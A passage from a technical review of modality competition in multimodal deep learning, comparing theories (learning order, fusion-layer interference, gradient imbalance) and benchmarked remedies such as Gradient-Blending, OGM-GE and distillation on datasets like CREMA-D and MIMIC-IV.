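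Signal strength matters too. With q = 3, the modality with the larger product of starting alignment and signal strength wins. If video's signal is twice as strong as audio's, but the starting alignment of its best neuron is 0.010 and audio's is 0.025, audio wins. Huang and colleagues proved that even a much weaker modality has some chance of winning.

The modalities compete separately for each class. A network might learn drumming from the sound and swimming from the pictures, using both inputs but learning only part of what each offers. Shuffling the soundtracks would lower this network's accuracy, so a test for claim (c) could miss the problem.

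The proofs concern very large numbers of classes, K. In one set of parameters that the paper uses, the correct feature in an insufficient example has a strength of about 1/K^0.05, while the competing features have a strength of 1/(log K)^c for some constant c. If c is 1 and we ignore other constants, the correct feature is still stronger at 400 classes (0.74 against 0.17), and the order reverses only beyond about 10³⁹ classes. The paper states that its results hold for a wider range of parameters, but it is better to read the theorems as a description of a mechanism than as a prediction for a network of ordinary size.

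### The product-classification experiment

Huang and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real network. They used a company's internal dataset of products, each with a photograph and a title, and split it into about 600,000 products for training and 10,000 for validation. The image and text encoders were six-layer transformers, and the joint network added their outputs and passed the sum to a linear classifier.

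The best unimodal network beat the joint one. Each modality was weak on some classes, as the data model assumes. Text, for example, did well on most classes but poorly on "auction". In linear probes, both of the joint network's encoders did worse than encoders trained alone, and its image encoder missed a few classes, such as "fabric", entirely.

This is good evidence that joint training left the encoders with gaps, but it doesn't show that the starting weights determined which classes each encoder missed. If they did, the missing classes should change when the same network is trained from different random starts, but the paper reports no such experiment. Unlike the networks in the theory, the ones tested also used attention layers and an Adam-type optimiser.

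### Data or luck?

| | Deep linear networks | Modality competition |
|---|---|---|
| Network | linear layers, squared error | one-layer encoders with a smoothed ReLU, cross-entropy loss |
| What decides the order | how strongly each input varies with the output | signal strength and the luck of the starting weights |
| What the network learns first | a whole modality | a different modality for different classes |
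| What happens to the other | the network learns it later if it has enough data | it stays near its starting weights |
| When the joint model does worse than the best unimodal one | when data are scarce or training stops early | when one modality has more insufficient examples than the other |

The two theories support different early explanations. The linear theory supports the idea that modalities learn at different speeds, but not the 2020 version of that idea, which was about overfitting per unit of useful learning. Peng and colleagues attributed gradient imbalance to a small residual, and the linear theory adds a second source. During the unimodal phase, B's gradient is small because B's own weights are small, even though the residual can still be large.

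Modality competition fits the gradient imbalance explanation more closely, because the modality learned first leaves little error for the other to learn from. It also counts against the capacity explanation, because the joint network does worse by failing to learn some features, not by memorising noise.

Explanations of what decides the order disagree largely because neurons with small weights can behave in different ways. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) analyses two cases in two-layer networks, though not for multimodal data specifically. If a neuron's output is proportional to its input weights, the strength of each pattern in the data determines the order. If the output depends on the square of those weights, as in a simplified form of attention, the neuron with the largest starting weights learns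 fastest, and the others barely change until it has finished.

Experiments tested this by changing one factor at a time. Making the patterns equally strong removed the later plateaus in linear networks but only shortened them in the attention model. Adding units had little effect on linear networks but shortened the plateaus in the attention model, because with more random draws the largest starting values are closer together. Larger starting weights shortened the plateaus in both models.

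The smoothed ReLU of the 2022 theory is of the second type. An ordinary ReLU is not, because its output is proportional to its input whenever the input is positive. If we replace the smoothed version in the 2022 network with an ordinary ReLU and keep the classifier fixed, the equations imply that each feature grows at a steady speed determined by the data, so a small head start stays small. Huang and colleagues defend the smoothed version as a standard stand-in for ReLU, but the choice affects whether a small head start grows.

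Which modality is learned first seems to be random when nothing in the data favors either one, as in the experiment by Wu and colleagues with two copies of the same input.

### Does the theory survive in realistic networks?

Both theories describe shallow or linear networks trained in tiny steps. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) studied deep ReLU networks that start from small weights, and showed that the best route away from the starting point has one dominant pattern in the deeper layers. In layer 16, for example, the strongest pattern is at least twice as strong as any other. This supports the idea that such networks begin by learning something simple, but it covers only the first escape from the starting point. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the rest of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

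The step-by-step order also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser that makes all the directions in a weight update about equally large. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns a pattern of strength s in time proportional to 1/s, so it learns a pattern of strength 4 four times faster than one of strength 1. The idealised Muon learns all the patterns at once, but the time each takes is proportional to √s, so the stronger pattern takes twice as long as the weaker one. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that the noise from small batches brings the sequential order back.

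Neither paper is about multimodal classifiers, but the point is relevant to the 2020 results. Adam keeps its steps large when gradients are small, so it should leave a saddle faster than plain gradient descent. If slow escape had caused the drop on Kinetics, the drop should have been smaller with Adam, but it was larger. This suggests that the unimodal phase was not the main cause there, though the evidence is indirect because Adam changes other things too.

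*RollingQ* (2025) presents another difficulty for the linear theory, which requires B's gradient to overtake A's at the end of the unimodal phase. In experiments on CREMA-D and Kinetics-Sounds with networks that fuse by attention, the audio encoder's gradient rose in the middle of training, as attention concentrated on audio, and the video encoder's gradient never overtook it. Both gradients then shrank together as the loss fell. A classifier that can fit its training labels mostly from one modality may therefore never reach the stage where it learns the other.

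*Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization* (2026) uses information theory to reach a similar conclusion without describing the course of training. It argues that once the audio features carry much of the information about the label, the video features only need to supply the rest for the training loss to reach zero, so the video encoder stays underfitted. This explains why learning of the second modality can stop early, but not which modality comes second.

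*SiMO* (2026) reports that a detector for self-driving cars did worse when trained jointly on camera images and LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, than with LiDAR alone. It suggests that LiDAR dominates because its 3D points give the positions of objects directly, while a network must infer depth from a flat image. This agrees with the linear theory's claim that the data determine which modality is learned first, but the paper bases its explanation on the nature of the sensors rather than a derivation.

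### What happens if the encoders start with a head start?

If the starting state determines which modality is learned first, training each encoder alone beforehand should change the result. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) added this stage to the 2022 model in *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion*. They combine a modality's signal strength and its best neuron's alignment into one number, its competitive strength, and examine its value when joint training begins.

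Separate training can widen one modality's existing lead, leave it roughly unchanged, or give the lead to the other modality. The network learns both only when their strengths end up balanced. Its error on new examples is then at most of order 1/K², whereas under competition it is at least of order 1/K.

On CREMA-D, Tang and colleagues trained the audio encoder alone for 5 epochs and varied how long they trained the video encoder. Extending the video stage from 1 epoch to 100 raised the final accuracy from 60.1% to 81.3%, so the state of the encoders before fusion matters a great deal. This fits the race between features, but it would also happen if the video encoder needed far more training than a joint run gives it. The need for balance between the encoders might explain why pre-training them did not fix the 2020 network's problem on Kinetics.

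### Cases where neither modality wins

Tabanelli, Mergny and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Thresholds in Multi-Modal Learning via the Spiked Matrix-Tensor Model*, found that learning one modality first can solve the problem. They studied two noisy sources that share a hidden pattern, as when two imaging techniques record the same medical condition. The pattern is easy to recover from one source, a table of numbers (a matrix), but very hard to recover from the other, a three-dimensional array (a tensor), on its own.

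Minimising a single error over both sources made the easy one much harder to learn. Extracting the pattern from the matrix first, and then using it as the starting point for the tensor, recovered the hidden patterns at noise levels as high as the best known efficient method could handle. So in this model the harder source interferes with learning the easier one, the reverse of what happens when a fast modality keeps a slow one from being learned. The task is to estimate hidden patterns, with no labels to predict and no neural network, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in classifiers. It shows that joint training can fail for reasons that neither of the other theories covers.

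*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports a more direct counterexample. It trained late-fusion networks on three modalities with very unequal access to the data, then tested each encoder separately.

| Share of data for each modality | Accuracy of encoders from the joint network | Accuracy of networks trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 99% | 6.7, 6.4, 2.6 | 6.5, 6.1, 74.4 |
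| 1%, 30%, 69% | 6.7, 6.0, 6.1 | 6.5, 63.8, 71.9 |
| 3%, 3%, 94% | 19.1, 18.3, 15.1 | 20.8, 20.9, 74.1 |

Both theories predict that the third modality would usually win, but its encoder did no better than the weak ones, and in the first row it did much worse. The paper attributes this to the network reaching zero training loss before any encoder had learned useful features. That sounds more like memorising than competition, and it fits the capacity explanation better than either theory of learning order. With less extreme splits, the encoders with more data did better, as expected.

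## Can interference inside the fusion layer explain the collapse?

The explanations so far attribute the collapse to the network's size, its training schedule or the gradients that reach its encoders. Chaudhuri and colleagues at Fujitsu Research of Europe and the University of Surrey call these "hypotheses and conjectures" and look for the cause in the layers that combine the modalities. In their theory, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, neurons in these layers respond to useful features of one modality and to noise from another. The noise cancels the useful features of the modality it came from, so the network gains nothing by learning them.

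The word "conjectures" is a little harsh, since the same paper credits Javaloy and colleagues with confirming that unequal gradients cause collapse in generative models. The paper also does not discuss the theories of learning order by Huang and colleagues and by Zhang, Latham and Saxe.

### Neurons that respond to more than one thing

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models has found polysemantic neurons.

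Suppose a neuron in the fusion layer responds to the sight of a drum kit and also receives the sound of drums and the hum of the camera from the soundtrack. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' account, the hum pushes the neuron up by about as much as the drums push it down, say +2 and −2, so the soundtrack contributes nothing in total. Strengthening the neuron's connection to the soundtrack then doesn't lower the loss, and the network learns to classify drumming from the pictures. They argue that noise interferes in this way more easily than useful features do, because noise is close to random and so overlaps slightly with almost any direction the layer uses.

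Features interfere with each other only when the layer has to represent more of them than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Sharing neurons does not by itself cause interference. If one neuron computes kit + hum and another computes kit − hum, both are polysemantic, but the next layer can recover the kit exactly by averaging them.

### Why training would mix the modalities

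The theory therefore needs a reason for the layer to be short of dimensions. It uses the *rank* of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions in it. A layer of 100 neurons that all compute multiples of the same weighted sum has rank 1. Earlier research found that deep networks tend towards low-rank solutions, especially when training also penalises large weights. The argument has three steps:

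1. As training goes on, the updates to a layer fall within a small number of directions.
2. Weights that pack many features into few dimensions lie closer to those directions than weights that serve one feature each, so training favours them.
3. Some of the packed features are useful features of one modality and noise from another, and they interfere.

To support the second step, the paper gives a limit on how far a group of weights can be from the favoured directions:

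distance ≤ γ^(−1/n)

Here γ is the number of features the weights encode per dimension, and n is the number of training steps so far. With four features per dimension, the upper limit is 0.25 after one step, 0.87 after ten and 0.999 after a thousand. With one feature per dimension, it is always 1. The advantage of shared weights therefore almost disappears early in training. It is also only a difference between upper limits, which is weak evidence about the actual distances. The proof contains a tighter limit, but γ doesn't appear in it.

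The theorem also assumes that every feature carries the same amount of unique information about the label. Chaudhuri and colleagues list the case where these amounts differ among their open problems.

Low rank also seems an unlikely obstacle in some of the paper's own experiments, such as the hospital tasks below, which are yes/no questions. A linear classifier needs only one weighted sum of its inputs to answer a yes/no question, and it can give the hum a weight of zero. Fusion networks are not linear, so a bottleneck is still possible, but the paper does not show that rank is scarce for these tasks.

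### How many neurons would the modalities share?

The first lemma puts a lower limit on the share of polysemantic neurons that mix modalities. It pairs up features at random and counts the pairs that come from different modalities. For m modalities,

share ≥ m(m − 1) × (size of smallest feature vector)² / (total size of all feature vectors)²

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe this as quadratic growth in the number of modalities, but the numerator and denominator both grow quadratically. If all the feature vectors have the same size, the formula reduces to 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for two modalities, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. Adding a modality can also lower the limit. For two feature vectors of 100 numbers each, the limit is 0.5, and adding a third vector of ten numbers lowers it to about 0.01.

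The formula also starts from neurons that are already polysemantic. It cannot tell us how many of those there are.

### A definition that no feature can meet

The paper's central theorem is about *conjugate features*, two features of the same modality that cancel each other. The definition requires that at least one of them has some predictive value, and that

I(z; y) + I(z\*; y) = 0 and I(zz\*; y) = 0

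where z and z\* are the features, y is the label, and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is never negative, so the sum can be zero only if both terms are. Neither feature would then have any predictive value, which contradicts the rest of the definition. The August 2025 revision of the paper contains this definition, and the open problems in Chaudhuri and colleagues' conference talk do not mention it.

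The intended meaning seems to be the one in the proof, where the useful feature and the noise push a neuron in opposite directions and add up to zero. But for the hum to cancel the drums in every clip, it would have to be present whenever the drums are, and equally loud. It would then predict drumming as well as the drums do, so it would not be noise.

Ordinary noise does less damage. Suppose half the clips show drumming, the drum feature is +1 for them and −1 for the rest, and the hum is +1 or −1 at random. Half the time their sum is 2 or −2, which is enough to tell whether the clip shows drumming, and the other half it is 0, which provides no information. The noise halves the information, but the network would still gain from learning the sound. So the theorem does not show that interference can eliminate a modality, though it remains plausible that noise makes one less useful.

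### Two remedies

The first remedy is knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). It works as follows:

1. Find out which modality the multimodal network relies on and which it ignores.
2. Train a new encoder for the ignored modality, so that its features for each example resemble those that the relied-on modality's encoder produces for the same example.
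3. Put the new encoder in place of the old one in the multimodal network.

To match the teacher, the student has to drop its noise, which should leave more dimensions for useful features. The paper's abstract presents this as proven, but the authors' talk lists part of the reasoning as an open "Distillation Denoising Conjecture".

The second remedy, explicit basis reallocation, aims for the same effect more directly and leaves the fusion layers as they are:

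1. After each encoder, add a small network that compresses the features and another that expands them to their original size.
2. Train a separate network, the discriminator, to tell from the compressed features which modality they came from.
3. Train the encoders and compressors to lower the classification loss while making the discriminator's job harder.
4. Train the expanders to lower the classification loss.

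Adversarial training alternates between the discriminator and the classifier every ten epochs and stops once task accuracy begins to fall. The features of different modalities become similar, as they do after distillation.

### Results on hospital records and digits

Most of the experiments use MIMIC-IV, which contains records from about 431,000 admissions of 180,000 patients. The inputs are clinical notes, laboratory values, demographics, diagnoses, procedures and medications. The tasks are to predict death within 90 days of discharge and readmission within 15 days. Chaudhuri and colleagues took three published multimodal models, including MUSE, and replaced the encoder of the modality that would otherwise collapse.

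| Model | Deaths: original | Distilled | Reallocated | Readmissions: original | Distilled | Reallocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grape | 0.884 | 0.901 | 0.910 | 0.709 | 0.723 | 0.749 |
| M3Care | 0.890 | 0.895 | 0.899 | 0.707 | 0.708 | 0.730 |
| MUSE | 0.920 | 0.935 | 0.938 | 0.735 | 0.740 | 0.760 |

The scores are AUROCs. Both remedies helped every time, though the paper gives no measure of variation between runs for these results. The gain of 0.018 for MUSE on deaths is about as large as the difference between two groups' versions of the same baseline. In *Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities* (2026), MUSE scored 0.900 on MIMIC-IV. The set-ups probably differed, so the difference doesn't invalidate a comparison within one study, but it shows how easily set-up details can shift a score by that much.

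Distillation results also depended heavily on the order of the teachers. When the network relied on several modalities, distilling from the weakest first and the strongest last gave 0.935. The four other strategies scored between 0.865 and 0.920, all below the undistilled MUSE, though some only slightly. Chaudhuri and colleagues used these scores to choose the best strategy and reported its score as the method's result, so that figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

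They also tested missing inputs by hiding each modality with a probability between 10% and 70% and filling the gap with the compressed features of the most similar available modality. Averaged over five missing rates, reallocation scored 0.853 on predicting deaths, against 0.824 for MUSE and 0.827 for M3Care. The paper reports p-values as low as 0.0027 for these comparisons. A Wilcoxon test cannot produce a value that small from five rates alone, so the test must have used more runs than the paper describes.

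In a smaller test with four modalities, filling gaps this way scored 0.783, compared with 0.784 for models trained on exactly the inputs that remained and 0.511 for filling the gaps with zeros. This is useful for hospitals, where records are often incomplete. It doesn't show that the network uses what is unique to each input, because features that can replace one another mostly carry what the modalities have in common.

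The other dataset, avMNIST, pairs pictures of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken ones. With the sound missing from 95% of examples, reallocation scored 95.3% and MUSE 94.2%. The dataset has only 1,500 examples, so one point is at most 15 examples.

### Do the measurements show interference?

To test the theory more directly, Chaudhuri and colleagues compared two versions of the encoder that collapses, one trained only through the fusion layers and one that also had its own classification loss. The version trained only through the fusion layers had a higher loss, and the gap widened as they added modalities. They give figures for a variant based on contrastive training.

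| Number of modalities | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, trained only through fusion | 27.7 | 52.9 | 91.2 | 167.3 |
| Loss, also trained directly | 8.0 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 9.6 |
| Gap | 19.7 | 46.4 | 85.9 | 157.8 |
| Lower limit on mixed neurons (equal sizes) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The gap grew eightfold while the limit grew by a factor of 1.6. The gap's growth looks roughly quadratic, as the paper's wording suggests, but the formula does not predict that.

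In another experiment, the paper increases β, the weight of the collapsing modality, and tracks the rank of the combined features. It gives no formula for β or the rank.

| Model | Encoder trained alone | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 6 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVAE (generative) | 198 | 477 | 421 | 398 | 110 | 96 |
| MMVAE, reallocated | – | 485 | 477 | 431 | 405 | 395 |
| GMC (contrastive) | 1255 | 1877 | 1330 | 1146 | 930 | 872 |
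| GMC, reallocated | – | 1912 | 1825 | 1709 | 1600 | 1588 |

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a sudden drop at a critical point. This description fits MMVAE but not GMC, whose largest drop came at the first step. They conclude that the network had to rely on noisy, shared features when forced to use the neglected modality.

Rank can also fall without any shared neurons, at least if it means effective rank, which counts directions in proportion to their strength. Suppose two modalities each supply 100 equally strong directions. Multiplying one modality's features by ten makes the other's negligible, and the effective rank falls from 200 to just over 100. It could fall below the effective rank of an encoder trained alone if joint training left the collapsing encoder with fewer useful directions, as might well happen if that encoder were undertrained.

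The most direct measurement of interference is also the hardest to accept. It uses a classifier trained to tell which modality a unimodal network's weights came from, then applied to the weights of a fusion layer with two modalities. A high cross-entropy is meant to show that neurons serve both. It was 5.66 for the ordinary network, 2.09 after distillation and 0.59 after reallocation. But a classifier that is completely unsure between two modalities has a cross-entropy of 0.69. At 5.66, the classifier typically gave the labelled modality a probability of about 0.3%, so it was confidently wrong. It was nearly undecided only on the reallocated network, where that probability was about 55%.

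The variance inflation factor is a better sign of entanglement. It measures how well the other features predict each feature, and is 1 when they don't. It rose from 1.15 with two modalities to 4.70 with five, and reallocation held it to 1.55. So features overlap more as modalities are added, but useful information shared by several modalities would raise the factor just as noise would.

### Could gradients produce the same results?

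Gradient imbalance could produce the gap between the two encoders without any interference, because the encoder with no loss of its own learns only from the shared residual. Adding modalities should widen the gap, since more of them would be fitting the labels.

The remedies don't distinguish between the explanations either. Distillation trains the weak encoder on its own target, outside the joint loss, so it would help an encoder that had received too little gradient. The paper's formula for reallocation uses only the loss on the final prediction, but slides from the talk show a sum of task losses on the compressed features. If each modality has its own term in that sum, the method includes the unimodal losses that accounted for much of the improvement in Gradient-Blending.

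None of the paper's comparisons includes Gradient-Blending, OGM-GE or any other method for balancing gradients. At one point, the proof of the second step relies on the rival account, citing Javaloy and colleagues and suggesting that the modalities' gradients may conflict locally. Interference and gradient conflict may be partly the same thing, since both arise where modalities share weights.

Training each encoder alone, freezing it, and then training only the fusion layers could distinguish interference in fusion from undertrained encoders. The encoders would receive no gradient from joint training, so it could not leave them undertrained. If the network still ignored a modality that adds useful information, the cause would be in the fusion layers or the classifier. The paper does not report this experiment.

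*Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) finds a different kind of damage after fusion. It compared the stronger modality's own branch with a unimodal model in seven combinations of datasets and encoders. When the modalities exchanged information through attention in both directions, that branch was on average 11.6 points less accurate than the unimodal model. The paper suggests this happens because the shared classifier never learned to work from one branch, which could happen without noise entering the features.

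Later papers have begun to build on the interference theory. *ModalImmune* (2026) cites entanglement in the fusion layers and rank bottlenecks as causes of collapse and designs its method around them. *MiMIC* only lists polysemantic collisions, along with dataset bias and conflicting gradients, among the causes that different researchers have proposed.

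## Do the remedies show which explanation is right?

Each explanation of the collapse suggests a remedy. Engineers can shrink or regularise the network if it is too large for its data, reweight the losses if modalities overfit at different rates, rescale the gradients if one encoder gets too little gradient, and train the encoders separately if joint training itself does the damage. However, a gain from one of these remedies may not show that the explanation behind it is right.

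A remedy's success supports an explanation only if the remedy changes the proposed cause and little else, and few remedies do. Gradient-Blending reweights the losses but also trains each encoder directly, OGM-GE adds noise that alone produced most of its gain, and basis reallocation may include unimodal losses. *Balancing Multimodal Learning via Online Logit Modulation* (2024) attributes the problem to modalities converging and generalising at different rates. Its remedy rescales each modality's class scores during training but also adds a new attention block for fusion, so either change could produce a gain. Kaffeza and colleagues were more careful when they compared balancing methods, removing an entropy term from one method to test its main idea alone.

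A single change can help for more than one reason. For example, slowing the audio encoder's learning limits how much it memorises and keeps the residual large for the video encoder.

### Seventeen remedies under one protocol

*BalanceBenchmark* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 methods on seven datasets. Within each dataset, every method uses the same encoders, optimiser and number of epochs. Seven of the methods change the loss, five change how the weights update, four change the features or the fusion step, and one resamples the training data. The table shows accuracy, with an average for each of the three larger groups.

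| Dataset | Best single input | Naive joint | Loss methods | Update methods | Feature and fusion methods | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-Sounds | 55.1 | 65.6 | 68.9 | 67.0 | 68.3 | 74.6 (MMPareto) |
| CREMA-D | 59.4 | 65.5 | 71.5 | 70.3 | 70.2 | 80.0 (MMPareto) |
| UCF-101 | 78.6 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 82.3 | 85.9 | 86.9 (AMCo) |
| Food-101 | 86.2 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 93.2 (MBSD) |
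| CMU-MOSEI | 80.6 | 79.0 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 79.4 | 81.2 (MMPareto) |
| BalancedAV | 65.3 | 73.3 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 75.5 (AGM) |
| VGGSound | 41.3 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 48.6 | 49.2 | 51.6 (unimodal teachers) |

The group averages are within two points of each other on every dataset except UCF-101. Scores vary far more within a group. On CREMA-D, the loss methods range from 67.2% to 80.0%. Gradient-Blending and MMPareto both add unimodal losses, but they score 71.6% and 80.0%. So we can predict little about how well a method will perform from the explanation that inspired it.

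Most of the benchmark also does not test the performance drop, because the naive joint network beat the best single input on six of the seven datasets. On the seventh, CMU-MOSEI, text alone beat the joint network by 1.6 points. Only three of the 16 methods tested there beat text alone, the best by 0.6 points.

The ranking may be unreliable, because the results table gives no measure of variation between runs and Di Hu co-authored both the benchmark and MMPareto, the method that came first on three datasets. In *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning*, Wei, Luo and Luo (2025) ran MMPareto on CREMA-D with the same encoder type, batch size and learning rate as the benchmark, and got 70.2%, almost ten points below the benchmark's result.

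In *Reconcile Gradient Modulation for Harmony Multimodal Learning* (AAAI 2026), Gao, Cao and colleagues reran 12 earlier remedies on three datasets, once with convolutional encoders and once with transformers. Gradient-Blending and OGM-GE, which come from different explanations, each won three of the six comparisons between them, never by more than 2.6 points. In the 2025 benchmark, Gradient-Blending had beaten OGM, which is OGM-GE without the noise, on six of seven datasets.

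### Do the remedies beat plain averaging?

The 2025 benchmark omits an obvious baseline, which is to average the predictions of separately trained unimodal models. Du and colleagues included it in their 2023 paper. They also tested a compromise, training the encoders separately, freezing them, and then training one linear classifier on the features from both.

| Dataset | Averaging | Classifier on frozen encoders | Naive joint | Gradient-Blending | OGM-GE |
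|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound | 46.1 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| Kinetics-400 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 74.3 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| UCF101 | 86.8 | 84.4 | 82.3 | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| ModelNet40 | 91.9 | 91.7 | 90.1 | – | – |

(The Kinetics-400 figure for Gradient-Blending and the VGGSound figure for OGM-GE come from those methods' own papers, so the comparison is less exact there.)

On UCF101, averaging beat every joint method by at least 2.8 points. On ModelNet40, it beat Wu and colleagues' remedy for greedy learning by only half a point. On VGGSound, it was clearly worse than joint training. On Kinetics-400, it did no better than the RGB model alone, which scored 74.9%, presumably because the audio model scored only 23.5%.

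Freezing the encoders also helps distinguish between the explanations, because joint training cannot damage frozen encoders. On VGGSound and Kinetics-400, freezing raised accuracy by 1.5 and 2.1 points over naive training, which suggests that naive training had harmed the encoders on those datasets.

On UCF101, however, the classifier on frozen encoders scored 2.4 points lower than averaging, although both used the same encoders. Du and colleagues split the classifier into its two halves. The RGB half scored 68.2%, against 77.1% for the RGB model, and the optical flow half scored 52.9%, against 75.0% for the optical flow model. The halves were trained together, so we should not expect each to do as well alone, but their combined score was also lower than that of averaging.

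The shared residual can explain this result, because once one half of the classifier fits the training videos, the other half gets little signal. Ordinary overfitting of the new layer is another possible explanation, since UCF101 has only about 7,000 training videos. Undertrained encoders can't explain the result, and neither can interference between features in hidden fusion neurons, because a linear classifier has no hidden neurons.

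### Teaching each encoder separately

In 2021, Du and colleagues proposed a way to keep joint training while protecting the encoders:

1. Train a separate teacher network on each modality.
2. Train a new joint network on the usual loss plus a penalty, which is the squared distance between each encoder's features and its teacher's features. The penalty has a weight of 50.

On VGGSound, this raised accuracy from 49.5% to 53.5%, with a spread of about half a point or less between runs. Modality dropout reached 51.4% and Gradient-Blending 50.4%. Using an earlier joint network as the teacher gave only 49.9%, so imitating a teacher alone is not enough.

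The most informative experiment gave a teacher to only one encoder. The table shows linear probes of both encoders.

| Teachers | Audio probe | Video probe | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 15.9 | 49.5 |
| Audio only | 46.3 | 9.0 | 48.8 |
| Video only | 40.8 | 24.5 | 49.6 |
| Both | 46.7 | 24.8 | 53.5 |

Improving either encoder made the other one worse. The network had the same size and inputs in every row, so this result is hard to explain by capacity, but we would expect it from gradient imbalance.

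Part of the method's success may still come from regularisation. In a probe on the training clips, the video encoder trained with a teacher scored 61.8%, while a network trained on video alone scored 99.5%. The encoder with a teacher nevertheless did slightly better on new clips, so the teachers may have kept the encoders from memorising the training clips.

Joint training also seems to have contributed little to the gain. In 2023, Du and colleagues used distillation to improve separate unimodal models and then trained a linear classifier on top of them. This scored 53.0%, half a point below the full method, and that gap is about the size of the variation between runs.

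The same paper shows that other remedies can raise accuracy without improving the encoders. On UCF101, Gradient-Blending beat naive training by 0.7 points, although probes of both its encoders were slightly worse (74.9% against 75.7% for RGB, and 44.5% against 48.1% for flow). OGM-GE raised the flow encoder's probe accuracy from 48.1% to 65.0% but lowered the RGB encoder's by two points. Better encoders do not guarantee better accuracy. Of six optimisers tested on VGGSound, AdaGrad gave the best video encoder, but its joint network scored 42.2%, against 49.5% with Adam.

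### When the label depends on both inputs together

Separate training must fail on some tasks. Du and colleagues built one by drawing pairs of random vectors and passing each vector through a random matrix to make two "modalities". The label is whether the original vectors point in broadly similar or broadly opposite directions. Neither input alone predicts the label, so unimodal models scored 51.4% and 51.8%, about the same as guessing, while a joint network scored 92%. No method of averaging the unimodal models' predictions could have helped, because neither model had learned anything about the label.

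In a mixed task with three classes, one class was recognisable from either input and the other two required both. The unimodal models scored about 70% and the joint network 94.4%.

Showing that real video datasets contain such features is harder. Du and colleagues point to classes where the joint network's accuracy exceeded the sum of the two unimodal accuracies. In the ten they list from Kinetics-400, the RGB model averaged 46.1%, the audio model 1% and the joint network 54.7%, while averaging the two unimodal models' predictions gave 46.3%. These classes were picked because the joint network did unusually well on them, so the gap partly reflects selection.

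The comparison with the sum has a bigger problem, because a model can beat that sum merely by adding evidence from the two modalities. Suppose a clip shows drumming. The pictures give scores of 2 for mowing, 1.5 for drumming and 0 for swimming, and the sound gives 0, 1.5 and 2. Both unimodal models are wrong, but adding their scores gives 3 for drumming and 2 for each of the others. A model can therefore classify this clip correctly without relating the sound to the pictures.

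The test can also miss paired features when the unimodal models are strong. Du and colleagues found no class in UCF101 that passed, but on the ten classes where joint training helped most, the RGB model averaged 62.5% accuracy and the flow model 57.8%. These averages add up to more than 100%, so the joint network could hardly have exceeded their sum.

Their practical advice does not depend on this test. They suggest training a linear classifier on frozen unimodal encoders and comparing it with plain averaging. If the classifier does better, as it does on VGGSound and Kinetics-400, they recommend joint training with unimodal teachers. Otherwise, they recommend averaging.

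### Is balance the right goal?

Many remedies try to make the network use its modalities more equally. Xu and colleagues tested this goal on CREMA-D by varying the settings of Gradient-Blending and another method, measuring imbalance as the difference between the two modalities' Shapley values. As the imbalance shrank, accuracy rose, levelled off, and then fell. At the most balanced settings, it could drop below that of naive training. They suggest that modalities contain different amounts of information, so forcing equal use makes the network undervalue the more informative one.

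Gao and colleagues also found a case where balancing the modalities did not improve accuracy. They measured each modality's share of the total squared size of the gradient steps during training. On Kinetics-Sounds, the naive network's shares were about 94% and 6%. A method called prototypical modal rebalance changed them to about 70% and 30%, but accuracy went from 65.7% to 65.6%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation*, studied why rescaling gradients helps when it does. Their method, AGM, first separates out each modality's part of the class scores, even in networks that fuse early:

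video's part = ½ × (scores with both inputs − scores with the video blanked + scores with the audio blanked)

The audio's part has the matching formula, and the two parts add up to the full scores. AGM then slows a modality when its lead exceeds its average lead so far, whereas OGM-GE slows any modality that is ahead.

To see what the method changes, Li and colleagues defined a *competition strength*. They trained a unimodal model, then used a linear function to predict its outputs from the joint network's final features. The competition strength is the share of the variation in those outputs that the function fails to predict, so 0 means the joint network kept the information in the unimodal model's outputs and 1 means it lost all of it.

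On CREMA-D with late fusion, naive training scored 61.1%, compared with 75.9% for video alone and 78.5% for AGM. With AGM, competition strength fell from 0.76 to 0.51 for video and rose from 0.46 to 0.66 for audio. The network kept more of the useful modality and less of the other, rather than becoming better at using both. Most of the 17-point gain came from undoing the neglect of video, since the final score was only 2.6 points above video alone.

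Li and colleagues conclude that modulation usually pushes a network towards its more informative modality. Their results on UR-Funny, a dataset for detecting humour, are a counterexample. Text was the best single input, but its competition strength rose from 0.45 to 0.51 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points. On AV-MNIST, which pairs pictures of digits with sound, competition strength fell for both inputs.

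These results show why it matters to distinguish the modality that dominates training from the more informative one. In this CREMA-D experiment, audio dominated the joint network but video was more accurate alone, so slowing audio helped. In Peng and colleagues' 2022 experiments on the same dataset, audio was the more accurate input. Which modality is more accurate evidently depends on the encoders, the number of frames, the training and the data.

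### The case for deliberate imbalance

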